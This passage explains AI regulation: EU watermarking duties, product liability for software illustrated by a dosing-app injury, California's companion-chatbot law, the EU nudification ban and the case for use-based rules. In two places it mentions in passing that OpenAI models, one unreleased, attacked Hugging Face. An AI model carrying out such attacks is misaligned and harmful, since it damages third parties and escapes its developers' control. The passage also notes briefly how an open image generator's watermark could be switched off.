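*Generative AI Transparency*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded that existing techniques did not sufficiently meet the requirements for any of the four types of content. The Act allows for this by requiring only what is technically feasible. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* notes that the final guidelines do not resolve this problem, particularly for text, and that much will depend on how strictly each national authority applies the standard.

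Until common standards exist, the Commission lets providers use their own detectors, provided these are compatible with other providers' detectors. But *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that research on language-model watermarks had hardly addressed what compatibility would involve. If a newspaper had to run a genuine photograph through 20 separate detectors, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly identifying it as AI-generated, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18 per cent.

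### Why open-weight tools are hard to reach

Article 50 applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is not a system. The European Commission says that people who publish open-source models as components have no marking duty, though it encourages them to build marking in. The duty falls on whoever turns the weights into an app and offers it under their own name. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that a company can easily acquire this duty, for instance by putting its brand on a tool that drafts text, but will find it hard to meet. The company can rely on marks that the model's developer provides, but it remains responsible if they are inadequate.

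Someone can run the weights at home without going through an app company. Early releases of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, added a watermark in a separate step that users could switch off by disabling one line of code. A developer can instead train the watermark into the weights, which makes it harder to remove. Even then, a user can train the model further to remove it or choose a model without one.

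A mark can show that a particular AI system made an image, but its absence is no evidence that a person made the image. If the public expects AI images to be marked, an unmarked fake may seem more credible.

As of 9 December 2026, no EU fine for failing to mark content was known. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. In China, the internet regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign that ended before the labelling measures took effect. The campaign covered several kinds of abuse, so the figure does not measure compliance with them.

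### Software under product liability law

Marking rules show where content came from but do not compensate people it harms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation for some injuries. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Courts have therefore not yet decided any cases under it.

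The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to prove three things:

- **Defect.** The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. A court can consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after sale.
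- **Damage.** The person suffered death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the loss of data not used for work.
- **Causation.** The defect caused the damage.

Someone injured by an AI system could find it very difficult to prove a defect without evidence held by the company. So if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

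Disclosure may not be enough, because engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. If technical complexity still makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

### One injury and the possible defendants

Suppose a patient in Lyon uses an app that reads photographs of prescriptions and calculates doses. The app company uses a model that a second company made by fine-tuning a third company's general-purpose model on medical documents. The app reads 2.5 milligrams as 25, the patient takes ten times the right dose, and the injury costs €80,000.

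The patient has a screenshot and hospital records, which should make the claim plausible. The court could then order the companies to disclose their test results and logs.

| Possible defendant | Why it might be liable | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| App company | It made the finished product | The app was as safe as people could expect |
| Fine-tuning company | It supplied a defective component | The fault lay in how the app used the model |
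| Original developer | Its model was already defective | The fault came from the fine-tuning |
| Importer or EU representative | The app company is outside the EU | The app was not defective |
| App store | It seemed to be the supplier and did not name a responsible company in time | It made clear who supplied the app |

If several of these companies are liable, the patient can claim the full €80,000 from any one of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. The patient does not have to work out which stage of training introduced the error. This suits AI well because the records are held by the companies rather than the patient.

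The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the original developer is a group of volunteers, the patient cannot claim compensation from it under the directive, but the app company remains liable for the defect it built into its product. A large company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services would have a weaker case for this exclusion.

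Companies might also argue that a wrong dose is only wrong information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim from a reader who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the article should have said minutes. The court reasoned that the advice, unlike the newspaper itself, was not a product. The new directive also says that information is not a product. The patient's case is stronger because the app is meant to calculate doses and got this one wrong. A person who receives bad medical advice in a general conversation with a chatbot would be closer to the newspaper's reader, and courts have yet to decide whether product liability covers such answers.

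Later updates can make a company liable too. If the app was safe in January but a new model introduced the error in June, the company cannot escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the patient installed the app. The same applies if the company controlled the software and failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe. If an outside company substantially modifies a product already on the market, it takes on the manufacturer's liability for the part it changed. The AI Act's one-third rule for modifiers does not apply here. Product liability depends on how the change affects safety, so a few hours of fine-tuning could be enough to make the outside company liable.

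The directive covers only harm to people, not to companies, and excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy when they occur alone. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the attack by OpenAI's models.

### Duties for particular services

Product liability covers almost every kind of software, but usually takes effect after someone gets hurt. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets conduct rules in advance for one type of service, "companion chatbots". These give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and most video-game characters.

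Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that the child should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for children. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

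The law applies to small models as well as large ones, which makes sense because emotional dependence doesn't require a frontier model. The definition is difficult because it depends on what a system is capable of. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss both spreadsheets and a user's loneliness, so its operator cannot safely rely on having marketed it for office work. The rules for children are weaker because they depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, which gives it some reason not to find out.

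The EU added a ban on "nudification" apps to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, and the ban started to apply on 2 December 2026. It is based on what a system generates rather than on the type of service. It covers systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

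A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result. The provider of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by forbidding nude images in its terms of use if a simple request still produces them.

The safeguards can include removing sexual images from the training data, filtering requests and responding to reports of abuse. A company that runs its own service can do all of this and correct failures quickly. Under the regulation, developers of open-source models can reasonably do less after release, but they must still plan for users who get around the safeguards without significant technical changes. Disabling one line of code would hardly count as a significant change, so developers of open image models have good reason to build protection into the weights.

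The fines are higher than those for unmarked content. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A small nudification company with €2 million in turnover would therefore risk at most €140,000. A profitable operator might accept that fine, so the power to take its system off the market matters more.

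No enforcement action was known a week after the ban began. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The regulation expressly leaves developers free to build the technical ability to generate images. Its duties for providers start only when they place a system on the market or put it into service.

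### The case for regulating use, and its limits

Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that most AI law should concern how people use a system. They compare a large pickup truck that a careful driver takes through a city at 10 miles per hour with a small car that a teenager drives at 90. The small car is more dangerous even though the truck is more powerful. Similarly, a modest model that gives medical advice may do more harm than a huge one in a research laboratory.

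One proposal would have developers disclose what data they used to train a model, so that an industry body or CAISI, the US testing centre, could rate where it is likely to work reliably. A model trained on records from North American hospitals, for example, might perform poorly in rural African clinics. Compute could still help decide which models deserve closer scrutiny.

The argument for rules based on use is strong for harms of this kind. An official can observe what a medical app does to patients, and courts have long experience with defective products, injured customers and misleading claims. Such rules also avoid burdening the developer of a weather model just because the model is large. The article is less fair to the EU, which has rules based on compute but already regulates context too, through its rules on high-risk systems.

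The car comparison also omits that governments not only set speed limits but require manufacturers to fit working brakes before selling a car. Waiting for a dangerous use makes sense when the harm is limited and someone can stop it or pay for the damage. But some AI risks arise before there is any product. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so rules that begin with a sale would not have applied to it.

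Liability also loses much of its force when the harm is greater than the company's wealth. Suppose Birch, the imaginary laboratory with $4 billion, has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million:

$100 billion / 1,000 = $100 million

But Birch can lose only the $4 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $4 million:

$4 billion / 1,000 = $4 million

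Birch would therefore have no financial reason to spend $10 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would prevent $100 million in expected harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference, but insurers would have to set premiums for a disaster with no history of claims. And if the disaster killed many people, no payment could compensate them.
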